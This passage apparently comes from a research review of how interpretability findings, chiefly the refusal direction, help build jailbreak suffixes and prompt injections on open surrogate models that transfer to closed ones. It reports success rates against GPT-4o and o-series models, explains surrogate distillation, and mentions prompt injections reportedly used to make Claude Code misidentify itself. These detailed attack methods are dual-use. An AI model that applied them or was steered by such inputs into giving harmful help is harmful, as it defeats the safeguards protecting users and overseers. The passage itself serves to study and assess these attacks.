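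Zhu and Zhu also give conditions for an exact match, but only within one layer, where attention heads gather information from earlier tokens. If everything else stays fixed, changing an existing token's activation can give a head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt. This is consistent with Mishra and colleagues' result, because Zhu and Zhu choose the change to fit the prompt and make no claim about the whole model.

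Prompts and ordinary steering vectors work quite differently across a whole model. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured an instruction's effect by subtracting a model's activations without the instruction from those with it. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, while a standard steering vector adds the same amount at every token. Vectors that imitated prompts by varying in strength from token to token steered better than standard ones.

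Steering also isn't always stronger than prompting. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for producing personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A prompt can supply knowledge and context that a single vector apparently can't.

### Prompts and steering as changes of belief

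Some researchers think the two methods are more alike than this suggests. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as the idea that it should answer as a narcissist would. Examples in the prompt are evidence for the concept, and steering changes how likely the concept seemed before any evidence. They put both into one equation:

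$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left side is the log odds of concept $c$ over its opposite $c'$, given the prompt $x$. On the right, $b$ is the starting point, $m$ is the strength of steering and $N$ is the number of examples. The constants $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the equation to the model's answers. When the total rises above zero, the behaviour becomes more likely than not.

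With invented values of $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach zero, because the square root of 16 is 4. If steering contributes 2, then 4 examples are enough, and if it contributes 4, the model needs none. In this account, someone without the weights can match a given amount of steering by putting enough examples in the prompt.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say things typical of a certain personality. Its predictions for held-out settings had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual answers. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the behaviour to become dominant. But choosing between yes and no is much easier than writing a useful answer to a harmful request, a task on which Akar found that text fell well short of steering.

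Mishra and colleagues call the belief account a useful abstraction but object that the internal states differ. They are right about the states, but Bigelow and colleagues use their equation to predict average answers, so the objection does not count against it.

The disagreement matters more when steering is very strong. Bigelow and colleagues found that their equation breaks down there, and suggest that the activations have left the range in which the model represents the concept normally. Effective steering can be far outside the natural range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the natural changes in activation when a model switches tasks. Their vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model, and steering at the natural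 scale did almost nothing. If a behaviour appears only under steering that strong, perhaps no number of examples would produce it, and successful steering is then poor evidence that an attacker could do the same with a prompt.

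## Experiments that turn internal findings into text and try it on closed models

An attacker who can't steer a closed model can download an open one, search for text that lowers the refusal component inside it, and then send that text to the closed model. Security researchers call the downloaded model a surrogate and the procedure a transfer attack. The attack requires the surrogate's weights, which are public, and text-only access to the closed model.

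Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with Llama 3 8B as the surrogate. They added the same piece of text to each of 50 harmful requests, and GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 76% of them. Text found by the same kind of search without interpretability got harmful answers to 56%. So a published finding about refusal in open models helped against a closed one, although tests on later closed models have mostly used a different kind of text.

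### How the search uses the refusal direction

Many automated jailbreaks add a string, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request. A program finds the suffix by making small changes and keeping those that improve a score. In GCG, the method that most later work builds on, the score is the probability that the surrogate begins its answer with a phrase of agreement. GCG uses gradients to shortlist tokens to try, and its suffixes usually look like gibberish. AutoDAN uses a similar score but starts from a human-written jailbreak prompt and varies the wording over many rounds.

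This score is imperfect because a model can open agreeably and then decline. Huang and colleagues therefore add a refusal penalty calculated from the surrogate's activations, and call the method IRIS. At each layer, the program takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, measures its component along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described, and squares it. In the earlier example with three-number activations, the original request had a component of 2.6 and the reworded one 0.2. Their squares would add 6.76 and 0.04 to the penalty, so the search would rank the second wording higher even if both made an agreeable opening equally likely.

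IRIS also uses the refusal direction to choose the target answer for its search. Working on their own copy of the surrogate, the researchers ablate the direction, record how the model then answers the harmful request, and use that answer as the target instead of a stock phrase.

On Llama 3 itself, GCG alone succeeded on 2% of 50 requests from AdvBench, and IRIS with GCG succeeded on 58%. Ablating the refusal direction succeeded on 94%, so the text recovered only part of the effect of steering, even on the model it was made for. When Huang and colleagues replaced the refusal direction with features from a sparse autoencoder, the success rate was only 16%.

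### Results on models the attacker could not inspect

For the closed models, Huang and colleagues prepared 50 texts on Llama 3, one for each of 50 AdvBench requests. They picked the text that worked on the most requests and tested it on 50 new AdvBench requests, without adjusting it for any target. The table gives the share of new requests that drew a harmful answer, according to a classifier.

| Target | GCG | GCG with refusal direction | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with refusal direction |
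|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |
| o3-mini | – | – | 28% | 66% |

The text made with AutoDAN and the refusal direction also succeeded on 54% of requests to o1-mini and 48% of requests to o1-preview, both OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. It succeeded on 90% of requests to deepseek-reasoner. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so this result shows transfer to another developer's model but not to a closed one.

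With only 50 requests, chance has a large effect on these figures. The usual 95% margin of error for a success rate $p$ on $n$ requests is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For GPT-4o, with $p = 0.76$ and $n = 50$, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true rate on similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The margin is 13 points for o3-mini and 14 for o1-preview.

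The rates are also for the best of 50 texts. Huang and colleagues chose it on one set of requests and tested it on another, so the choice shouldn't have inflated the score much, but a typical text does worse. On o1-mini, 538 of 2,500 attempts with the various IRIS texts succeeded (22%), compared with 54% for the best text.

It isn't clear how much access to the target was needed to choose the best text. In one place the paper defines the best text separately for each pair of surrogate and target, which would mean sending the target up to 2,500 queries beforehand. Elsewhere it describes an attacker who queries the target once per request. The target's owner could much more easily notice an attacker who had to test every text on it.

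Success rates fell on requests from a different collection. On 200 HarmBench requests, the same method reached 56% on GPT-4o, 43% on o1-mini and 26% on GPT-4 when scored with HarmBench's own classifier. Scoring with the classifier from the main experiment gave 44%, 36% and 32% for the same three models. The 12-point difference between the classifiers on GPT-4o is larger than the margin of error, which is about 7 points.

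### How much the refusal direction added

Adding the refusal direction to AutoDAN raised success by 18 to 38 points on the five OpenAI models in the table. Adding it to GCG raised success by 20 to 66 points on the four models with both scores. The gain on any one model is uncertain because both scores have a margin of error. For AutoDAN, the gain is 20 points on GPT-4o, give or take about 18, and 38 points on GPT-4, give or take about 17. These margins treat the two scores as independent, but the true margins are probably somewhat smaller because the attacks with and without the direction faced the same requests. The gain appears in all nine comparisons, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

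Its size depends heavily on what the attacker does with the texts. For AutoDAN on GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues report three cases:

| Use of the 50 texts | Without refusal direction | With refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Each text only on the request it was made for | 2% | 54% |
| The best text on every new request | 56% | 76% |
| All 50 texts on every new request | 70% | 86% |

In the first case, nearly all the success came from the refusal direction. In the other two, much of the success came from making many texts and either finding a good one or trying them all. Ordinary AutoDAN evidently produces text that transfers well occasionally, and an attacker who can test enough of it will find some. The refusal direction makes such text far more common, so the attacker makes fewer failed attempts, which matters more against a company that watches for them.

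On GPT-4o, the choice of search method made a bigger difference than the refusal direction. Switching from GCG to AutoDAN added 54 points, whether or not the attack used the refusal direction. AutoDAN starts from a human-written jailbreak, so Huang and colleagues describe the version of IRIS that uses it as only partly automatic. They don't report a score for the starting prompt alone, so it is hard to say how much of AutoDAN's 56% came from the search rather than the prompt. The fully automatic version of IRIS reached 22%.

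Huang and colleagues also compared IRIS with SCAV, a 2024 interpretability method that trains a classifier on the surrogate's activations to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, then uses it to guide AutoDAN. In their tests, SCAV raised success on GPT-4 from AutoDAN's 14% to 54%, slightly above the 52% for IRIS. On GPT-4o it reached 60%, only 4 points better than AutoDAN alone. With all 50 texts to try on each request, SCAV did as well as IRIS or better, at 92% against 86% on GPT-4o and 80% against 78% on o3-mini. IRIS's lead over SCAV therefore understates what interpretability contributed, since both methods use it.

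The comparison may also overstate IRIS's advantage. The researchers tuned IRIS on Llama 3 but mostly ran the older methods with their published settings. IRIS also changes the answer that the search aims for as well as adding the penalty, so the gain comes from both changes, although both depend on the refusal direction. The refusal direction didn't always help. Adding it to AutoDAN lowered success from 70% to 56% on a version of Mistral 7B with extra training against jailbreaks.

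Based on one group's experiments, a reasonable estimate is that using the refusal direction added 20 to 40 points to the success rate of an attacker who picked one good text and used it on the OpenAI models available by early 2025. The gain could be larger for an attacker who can't test many texts, as it was on GPT-4o. It is often smaller for one who can send dozens of attempts per request, and there was no gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where AutoDAN and IRIS both reached 96% with 50 texts.

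### What the text does inside a model

Huang and colleagues checked that their suffixes worked on Llama 3 in the way they intended. Harmful requests produced activations well aligned with the refusal direction in the later layers, and adding a successful suffix reduced that alignment almost to the level of harmless requests. Outsiders can't make this measurement on GPT-4o, so although the suffixes worked there, they may have worked in some other way, for example because GPT-4o responds to the same style of prompt.

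*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) compares such text with steering in more detail. It introduces Subspace Rerouting, which Akar's search for steering-like prompts resembles. The method first finds the regions of activation space where a model treats requests as harmless, then searches for added text that moves a harmful request into them. The experiments focused on four small open models with between 1 and 3 billion weights.

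The most effective version used linear classifiers, which draw a flat boundary between harmful and harmless activations. It succeeded on 80% to 91% of AdvBench requests, depending on the model. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 85% with Qwen2.5 1.5B and 53% with Gemma 2 2B, but only 6% and 0% with the two Llama 3.2 models. Winninger and colleagues filtered out refusals, used a language model to judge whether the remaining answers were harmful, and checked doubtful cases by hand. Some attacks on the smallest Llama model took 14 seconds to prepare.

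A version that used refusal directions instead of classifiers did worse on three of the four models, at 40% to 54%. Winninger and colleagues had expected the two versions to perform similarly, because the classifiers' boundaries turned out nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. They suspect they chose a poor score for the second version. A third version, which tried to disable parts of the model that respond to harmful words, did even worse. Knowing where a model represents refusal therefore doesn't guarantee a good attack, because much depends on how the search uses that knowledge.

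Models that didn't refuse didn't always give harmful help either. The requests used to train the classifiers were mostly about hacking, and many of the resulting texts led models to discuss bombs but then write a harmless Python class called "Bomb".

Winninger and colleagues compared their added text with direct edits to the activations at four layers, using the same harmful requests on Llama 3.2 1B. The edits pushed activations away from the refusal direction, but they drifted back between the edited layers. The added text kept them away from that direction through the rest of the model, including at layers the search hadn't targeted. The edited activations also remained unlike any the model normally produces, while those produced by the added text resembled activations from random text.

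The text did not reproduce the steered activations, which agrees with what Mishra and colleagues proved. The experiment also supports the objection that an attacker doesn't need to reproduce them, because in this model the text had a steadier effect on refusal than the edits did, while keeping the activations within their normal range.

However, the shift in activations had to last through the model's later layers. When Winninger and colleagues aimed their text at a single middle layer of the same Llama model, the activations there moved to the harmless side, but later layers moved them back and every attempt failed. Aiming at one middle and one late layer succeeded in 54% of attempts, and aiming at three layers spread through the model succeeded every time.

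### Experiments where the internal signal added little

The IRIS and Subspace Rerouting results suggest that measuring refusal inside the model can improve a search, but Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Before Decoding* that the benefit depends on the model. Their method, Mechanistic AutoDAN, stops the surrogate partway through its layers and uses a small classifier to estimate from the activations how likely the surrogate is to refuse. That estimate replaces AutoDAN's usual score, which requires a full run.

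On two models with 3 and 4 billion weights, Mechanistic AutoDAN succeeded on 82% to 100% of 100 requests, close to ordinary AutoDAN's 100% and 87%. Collu and colleagues then reversed the signal, so that the search kept the prompts the classifier rated most likely to be refused. The success rate barely changed, at 89% to 99%. The signal therefore contributed little on these models, and most of the success came from repeatedly swapping words for synonyms and testing the results.

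They also tested AutoDAN's starting prompt without any search. It succeeded on 34% of requests to the 3-billion-weight Llama model, 4% of those to the smaller Qwen model and none of those to Qwen-3.6-27B, an open-weight model from 2026. So AutoDAN's success on the harder models came almost entirely from the search, which makes it less likely that the human-written starting prompt alone explains its success on GPT-4o.

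The internal signal seems to have mattered more on Qwen-3.6-27B. The attack succeeded about 30% of the time when its classifier read the first layer, where the model has processed little of the request's meaning, and around 80% of the time when it read a later layer. Ordinary AutoDAN did better, at 89%, but each round of its search took about two and a half to four times as long. Collu and colleagues did not repeat the reversal test on this model, so the evidence that the signal helped is less direct.

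Collu and colleagues also tried prompts made on each of the three models on the other two. The best result on Qwen-3.6-27B came from prompts made on the smaller Qwen model, where the internal signal raised success from 15% to 38% in the best of eight versions. Across all pairs of models and versions, prompts made with the internal signal transferred better than ordinary AutoDAN's in 21 of 44 comparisons, about what one would expect if the signal made no difference. The gains were concentrated in versions that read the middle layers. That may be a real pattern, and IRIS also worked best with a refusal direction from the middle of Llama 3, but Collu and colleagues noticed it after seeing the results. All their targets were open-weight models.

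### A high score that came from the judge

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, tested an idea very similar to IRIS and reported success rates of up to 91%. Their method, Activation-Guided GCG, drops the agreeable opening from the score altogether and only reduces the refusal component. They ran it on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and judged the same answers in three ways:

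| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard judge | HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal direction at one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Refusal direction at all layers and tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Directional ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The first measure, the same crude test that Mishra and colleagues used, counts 39% of plain requests as successful, but neither classifier found any harmful answers among those responses. The text that scored 91% produced harmful answers to 1% of requests according to HarmBench's judge and 9% according to Llama Guard. It changed how Llama 2 refused, or made its answers useless, far more often than it got real help.

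The same judges found harmful answers to more than half of the requests after directional ablation, so the model could give such answers, but the text failed to elicit them. Cakar and colleagues ran short searches because they had limited computing power, and longer ones might have done better. A search that only reduces the refusal component also has nothing to keep the answer on topic, whereas IRIS aims for an answer that the surrogate gave after ablation.

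This problem doesn't account for the results on GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues rejected checking for refusal phrases as a measure because it overestimates success. They instead used an earlier version of Llama Guard and had people correct its mistakes. When they inspected answers by hand, they found that Llama Guard was more likely to miss a harmful answer than to flag a harmless one.

Cakar and colleagues also developed Soft-GCG, a faster version of GCG that lets each position in the suffix hold a mixture of tokens during the search, then settles on a single token for each. On Google's Gemma 3 models, it succeeded 58% of the time against the version with 1 billion weights, 34% against the one with 4 billion and never against the one with 12 billion. These figures come from the lenient test, so the zero is more reliable than the others. But the zero comes from one method run with little computing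 power. Soft-GCG tries to make the model's reply open agreeably and ignores the refusal direction, so its failure on the largest of these models doesn't show that a search guided by refusal would also fail.

### Transfer to newer closed models

The newest closed model in the IRIS experiments was o3-mini, from early 2025. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tried suffixes on several later closed models and found that very few transferred. Their attacks were prompt injections against simulated assistants that handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace chat. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email, which is a stricter test than having a classifier judge text.

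The injections came from running ordinary GCG on Qwen3-4B, and the transfer test used only cases in which at least some attempts on that model had worked. On Qwen3-4B, injections made for a single task succeeded 61% of the time, and those made to work across many tasks succeeded 48% of the time. Larger Qwen models evidently share some of the same weaknesses, since the injections succeeded on them between 22% and 36% of the time. The success rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly more vulnerable, at 7.7% for the many-task injections.

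Ordinary GCG was already failing on older leading models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-4o and none to GPT-4, and using the refusal direction raised those figures to 22% and 30%. A result below 2% on GPT-5 is therefore about what one would expect from GCG without interpretability. Hofer and colleagues did not try suffixes made with the refusal direction, so the GPT-5 result does not show that transfer attacks on leading models have stopped working.

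The refusal direction may not have helped them, because models don't normally refuse to send an email. An assistant resists a prompt injection by recognising that the instruction came from a document and not from its user. An attacker would probably need a different internal signal, one that reflects whether the model treats a passage as an instruction or as information. These experiments don't show whether such a signal exists in a usable form or whether text that exploits it would transfer.

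Results from Hofer and colleagues cast doubt on how much access to a surrogate's gradients helps in this setting. When they chose GCG's replacement tokens at random, without using gradients, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time in two of the simulated workplaces, compared with 25% for standard GCG. A method that only queries the target and uses another language model to write the injections did better overall than both forms of GCG. It also did better on GPT-5, where it succeeded about 5% of the time.

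Jailbreak suffixes made without interpretability have also transferred poorly to models newer than GPT-3.5. To discourage refusal, *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the surrogate's refusals and penalises any suffix that makes similar sentences likely. Its suffixes, made on Vicuna 7B, an older open model, succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for ordinary GCG. They succeeded on only 8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% to Gemini 2 Flash.

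This comes closest to testing whether an attacker could get the benefit of IRIS by watching outputs alone. The 8% on GPT-4 Turbo is well below the 30% that IRIS with GCG reached on GPT-4, which hints that the internal signal carries information that the surrogate's written refusals don't. But the two teams used different surrogates, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are different models. Settling the question would require running both methods on the same surrogate and target.

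More attempts can partly make up for the weaknesses of an ordinary suffix. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) trained a small generator on 1,686 existing GCG suffixes from three open models. The generator produces new suffixes almost instantly. With 100 tries per request, at least one try succeeded on 99% of 100 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% of those to GPT-4o. An earlier generator reached 22% on GPT-4o with the same number of tries.

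The 45% is lower than the 76% that IRIS with AutoDAN reached on GPT-4o with a single text, although the requests and judges differed. On the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model, Rajput and Subramanyam found that success fell from 96% with 100 tries to 5% with one. They don't give a single-try figure for GPT-4o, but it is probably far below 45%. Their results fit Huang and colleagues' experiments, where making and testing many texts achieved much of what the refusal direction did.

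GPT-4o dates from 2024, so SALSA provides no evidence about the closed models that companies offer now. The best evidence that interpretability helps against a recent closed model is still the rise from 28% to 66% on o3-mini. A rival could repeat that experiment on a current model with a downloaded surrogate and an account, but would also have to get past defences outside the model. When Huang and colleagues sent their texts to o1-mini, an apparent input filter blocked 1,023 of the 2,500 attempts before they reached the model.

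## Why attacks carry over between similar models, and whether imitation helps

An attack prepared on one model is more likely to work on another if the two models represent ordinary text in similar ways. An attacker may be able to make a surrogate model more like the target by training it on the target's answers. US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models' answers on a large scale, but the alleged purpose is to build better products, not to prepare attacks.

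### Comparing two models by their neighbours

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 inputs to each model ten times. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. A single try would have been misleading, because the ten scores for nearly one input in five included both 0 and 1.

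Because activations from different models can't be compared number by number, Angell and colleagues looked at which requests each model places close together. Suppose two models process the same five harmless requests, and a researcher notes which other request has the nearest activation:

| Request | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
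| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Tax form | Mortgage | Mortgage |
| Mortgage | Tax form | Soup recipe |
| Poem | Bread recipe | Tax form |

Each row gives one link per model. The models have three links in common and seven different links between them, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. In general, if $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the two sets of links,

$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

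Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless requests and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. A similarity of 0.43 means that the two models share about 60 of a request's 100 neighbours on average. Rotating or rescaling all of a model's activations does not change the similarity.

The researchers took the activations from the last token of each request, 80% of the way through the layers. They chose that depth because it predicted transfer best, so the measure might do slightly worse on models they didn't test.

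### What similarity predicts

The 20 models form 380 source-target pairs. For each pair, Angell and colleagues checked whether an input's average score on the source predicted success on the target. Their measure is, in effect, how often an input that worked on the target had scored higher on the source than an input that failed on the target, which would be 50% by chance.

Highly similar pairs never showed weak transfer by this measure. Transfer between dissimilar models varied and was sometimes strong. An attacker can therefore expect attacks developed on a very similar surrogate to transfer well, though a dissimilar surrogate may also work by chance.

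In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the pattern strengthens with size. But only six of their models were that large, which makes 15 pairs, and in four of those both models came from the same family.

The source model could rank the inputs in exactly the right order even if only a handful of them worked on the target, and Angell said that many of the success rates were quite low.

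Transfer also depends on the kind of jailbreak. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the later title of the same work, reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than ones that disguise the request in a cipher. A cipher works only if the model can decode it but doesn't recognise the request as harmful, and models differ in both respects. Persona jailbreaks use ordinary language, which all the models have learned to process. People can write them without seeing inside any model, so some of the attacks that transfer best don't require interpretability.

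Similar models also tend to come from the same family. They may share training data, and some smaller models learned from larger ones, so they could have the same weaknesses for reasons unrelated to how they represent harmless requests. Someone in the audience at Angell's talk objected that a model before and after refusal training would have nearly identical activations for most text, but would refuse very different requests. Angell replied that harmless requests were the harder test, and that finding a correlation even so made the result stronger. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but Angell accepted that one could construct a counterexample.

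### What makes a suffix carry over

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models to see what successful attacks do. They used GCG on four open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion weights, making 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests (10,000 per model). They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, so most of their results concern transfer between requests within one model.

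Their main measure is how far a suffix moves the activation away from the refusal direction:

$$\text{push} = a_{\text{request}} \cdot r - a_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot r$$

In the earlier three-number example, a request had a component of 2.6 along the refusal direction and a reworded version had 0.2, so the push is 2.4. The rewording also moved the activation by about 5 in directions unrelated to refusal. Ball and colleagues also measured this sideways movement and how strongly each request activated the refusal direction before they added a suffix.

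Larger pushes succeeded more often on all four models. With the other factors at their average values, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B and about 37 on Llama 2 7B. Sideways movement had a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the one it was tried on was a poor predictor of success. On Vicuna 13B, how strongly the request activated the refusal direction to begin with mattered even more than the push, and requests that activated it strongly were much harder to jailbreak.

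These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also changed GCG to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2 1B, the best setting raised success across 20 requests from 1.4% to 2.1%, a relative gain of over 50%, but nearly all the suffixes still failed. The two strongest settings lowered the success rate. IRIS, which also changes the target answer, achieved much larger gains on OpenAI's models.

The evidence on transfer between models is thinner because it comes from a single pair. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B often worked on Qwen2.5 3B, and a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied their odds of success by nearly 4. Suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama too rarely to show any pattern.

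Ball and colleagues describe this as better transfer from the more aligned model to the less aligned one. Attacks may transfer better when they are prepared on a surrogate that is hard to break. Qwen could also be vulnerable to more suffixes regardless of their source, since it was the easier model to break with suffixes made on itself. Separating the two explanations would require testing several surrogates of differing robustness against one common target.

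The neighbour measure gives the same similarity between Llama and Qwen in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. The difference must come from how robust the target is and how strong the attack is to begin with.

### Training a surrogate to imitate the target

If similarity helps attacks transfer, an attacker could try to make a surrogate more similar. Angell and colleagues did this by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. They used three pairs from different families:

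| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 14B |

Each student made one training pass over the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The teacher received no harmful requests, so a company watching for jailbreak attempts would have seen nothing unusual. The training data also included 5,120 refusals that the student had written beforehand. Angell explained that without these refusals, the training destroys the student's safeguards, and the student would then be little use for finding out what gets past a refusal.

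Similarity between Gemma and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two shared about 59 of each request's 100 neighbours, up from 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, most of the rise came early in training, and similarity levelled off well before the end.

Angell and colleagues then made new attacks on each student, before and after distillation. As in IRIS, they took the target answers for GCG from the student with its refusal direction ablated, but they left out the refusal penalty. The attack therefore needs an interpretability finding and write access to the student, but no access to the teacher's internals.

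Attacks made on the distilled student worked better on the teacher for all three pairs. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest models, almost 50% for larger ones and higher for the largest. These are relative gains, so 50% could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 60%. The success rates cover only attacks that worked well on the student, so an attacker who counted every suffix would see lower rates.

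The 10,329 ready-made inputs also transferred better, though Angell called that gain "a little bit marginal". Distilling the student doesn't change the teacher, so each of these inputs works on the teacher exactly as well as before. Only the student's responses change, and they determine which inputs count as strong. Suppose 100 inputs work on the original student and 40 of them also work on the teacher. If the student learns to refuse 30 of the inputs that the teacher refuses, the transfer rate rises from 40% to 57% (40 of 70) with no new successes on the teacher.

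Something like this happened with one role-play jailbreak, which scored almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B and failed on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, the jailbreak largely stopped working on it. With ready-made jailbreaks, then, a distilled student mainly helps the attacker discard the ones that would fail and so send the target fewer suspicious requests. The newly made suffixes are better evidence that imitation gives the attacker new attacks, although a change in which suffixes count as strong could account for part of that gain too.

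It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from imitating this particular teacher. When someone at the talk suggested that Qwen's new resistance might be a side effect of any extra training, Angell said they didn't have enough evidence to distinguish between the two explanations. Training a student on a third model's answers and then attacking the original teacher would help settle the question.

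The experiment covers only three pairs, one training setting and one kind of new attack. All the work in the paper took less than two weeks on one server with eight graphics processors, so many companies and research groups could repeat the experiment against a closed model if they could collect that model's answers.

### Rivals who already copy

Rivals reportedly collect answers already. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory about large-scale distillation by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through access resellers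 known as "transfer stations".

The advisory describes the copying of abilities such as reasoning, software engineering and legal work. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Some details look doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but they date R1 to early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

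The agencies don't accuse any of the six of using its models to prepare attacks. They do report that MiniMax used prompt injections to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, behave as though it were a MiniMax product, but the purpose of this manipulation was to use the tool rather than sabotage it.

A company that copies a model may therefore also gain a surrogate for attacking it. This is an inference, but the experiment by Angell and colleagues makes it plausible. Their student models needed only 52,000 harmless answers, far fewer than the millions of exchanges in the advisory. If that many answers are enough, the alleged campaigns have collected more than they need.

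They may not have collected the right kind of data, however. Similarity levelled off early in the experiments, so a hundred times as much data might add little. A company building a product also learns from several sources. The advisory lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among Moonshot AI's sources, and a student trained on all of them may not closely resemble any one of them. The company then adds its own refusal training, so the finished model may refuse different requests, or refuse the same ones for different internal reasons.

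The student's size relative to its teacher is another uncertainty. Angell and colleagues always made the student smaller because they expected anyone attacking a leading closed model to do the same. But their students had between about 40% and 90% as many weights as their teachers, and the largest teacher had 27 billion. A rival's student might be a much smaller fraction of its target's size, and people outside the target's developer may not know how small. Distilling a larger Llama model into a smaller one barely changed their similarity, which Angell and colleagues interpret as a limit set by the student's capacity. The student may also have had little left to learn from the teacher because both came from the same family.

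The attacker can't check the result directly either, because the neighbour measure requires activations from both models and the owner of a closed model doesn't provide them. The attacker would have to judge the surrogate by trying attacks on the live system, which risks drawing the attention that using a surrogate is supposed to avoid. Angell knew of jailbreak researchers who had received emails from leading AI companies asking what they were doing.

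The agencies recommend that American companies watch for unusual patterns of use and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Training on altered answers would probably produce a worse surrogate as well as a worse product. But someone who only wants a surrogate could stop after tens of thousands of ordinary questions, which would be much harder to notice than an industrial campaign.

Others may benefit from the copying too. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models. If the advisory is right, anyone can download a model that has learned partly from Claude or GPT and use it as a surrogate without querying either. Researchers could test whether the copying makes attacks developed on such a model transfer better to Claude or GPT, which would be better evidence of the danger than the three small pairs. The prompt injections that Hofer and colleagues made on Qwen3-4B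 almost always failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Qwen3-4B came out before the copying that the agencies attribute to Alibaba.

Imitation probably helps an attacker modestly, but it isn't required, since text that Huang and colleagues made using an ordinary Llama 3 8B often worked on GPT-4o.

### Moving the steering vector itself

A steering vector is harder to reuse on another model than a text attack. Suppose, for example, that two networks each take in two numbers and output the first. Network A stores the numbers in their original order and reads off the first. Network B stores them in reverse order and reads off the second. Their outputs are identical for every input.

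Adding 1 to the first input number raises both outputs by 1, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. Adding the vector $(1, 0)$ to the stored numbers instead raises network A's output by 1 but doesn't change network B's, because B reads the other position. This internal edit doesn't transfer, even though no user could tell the two networks apart.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves this kind of difference in a simple setting and then tests for it in language models, where attacks built in one model's internal representations jailbroke that model but failed on others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports that such attacks can transfer when the models' internal geometries are similar enough.

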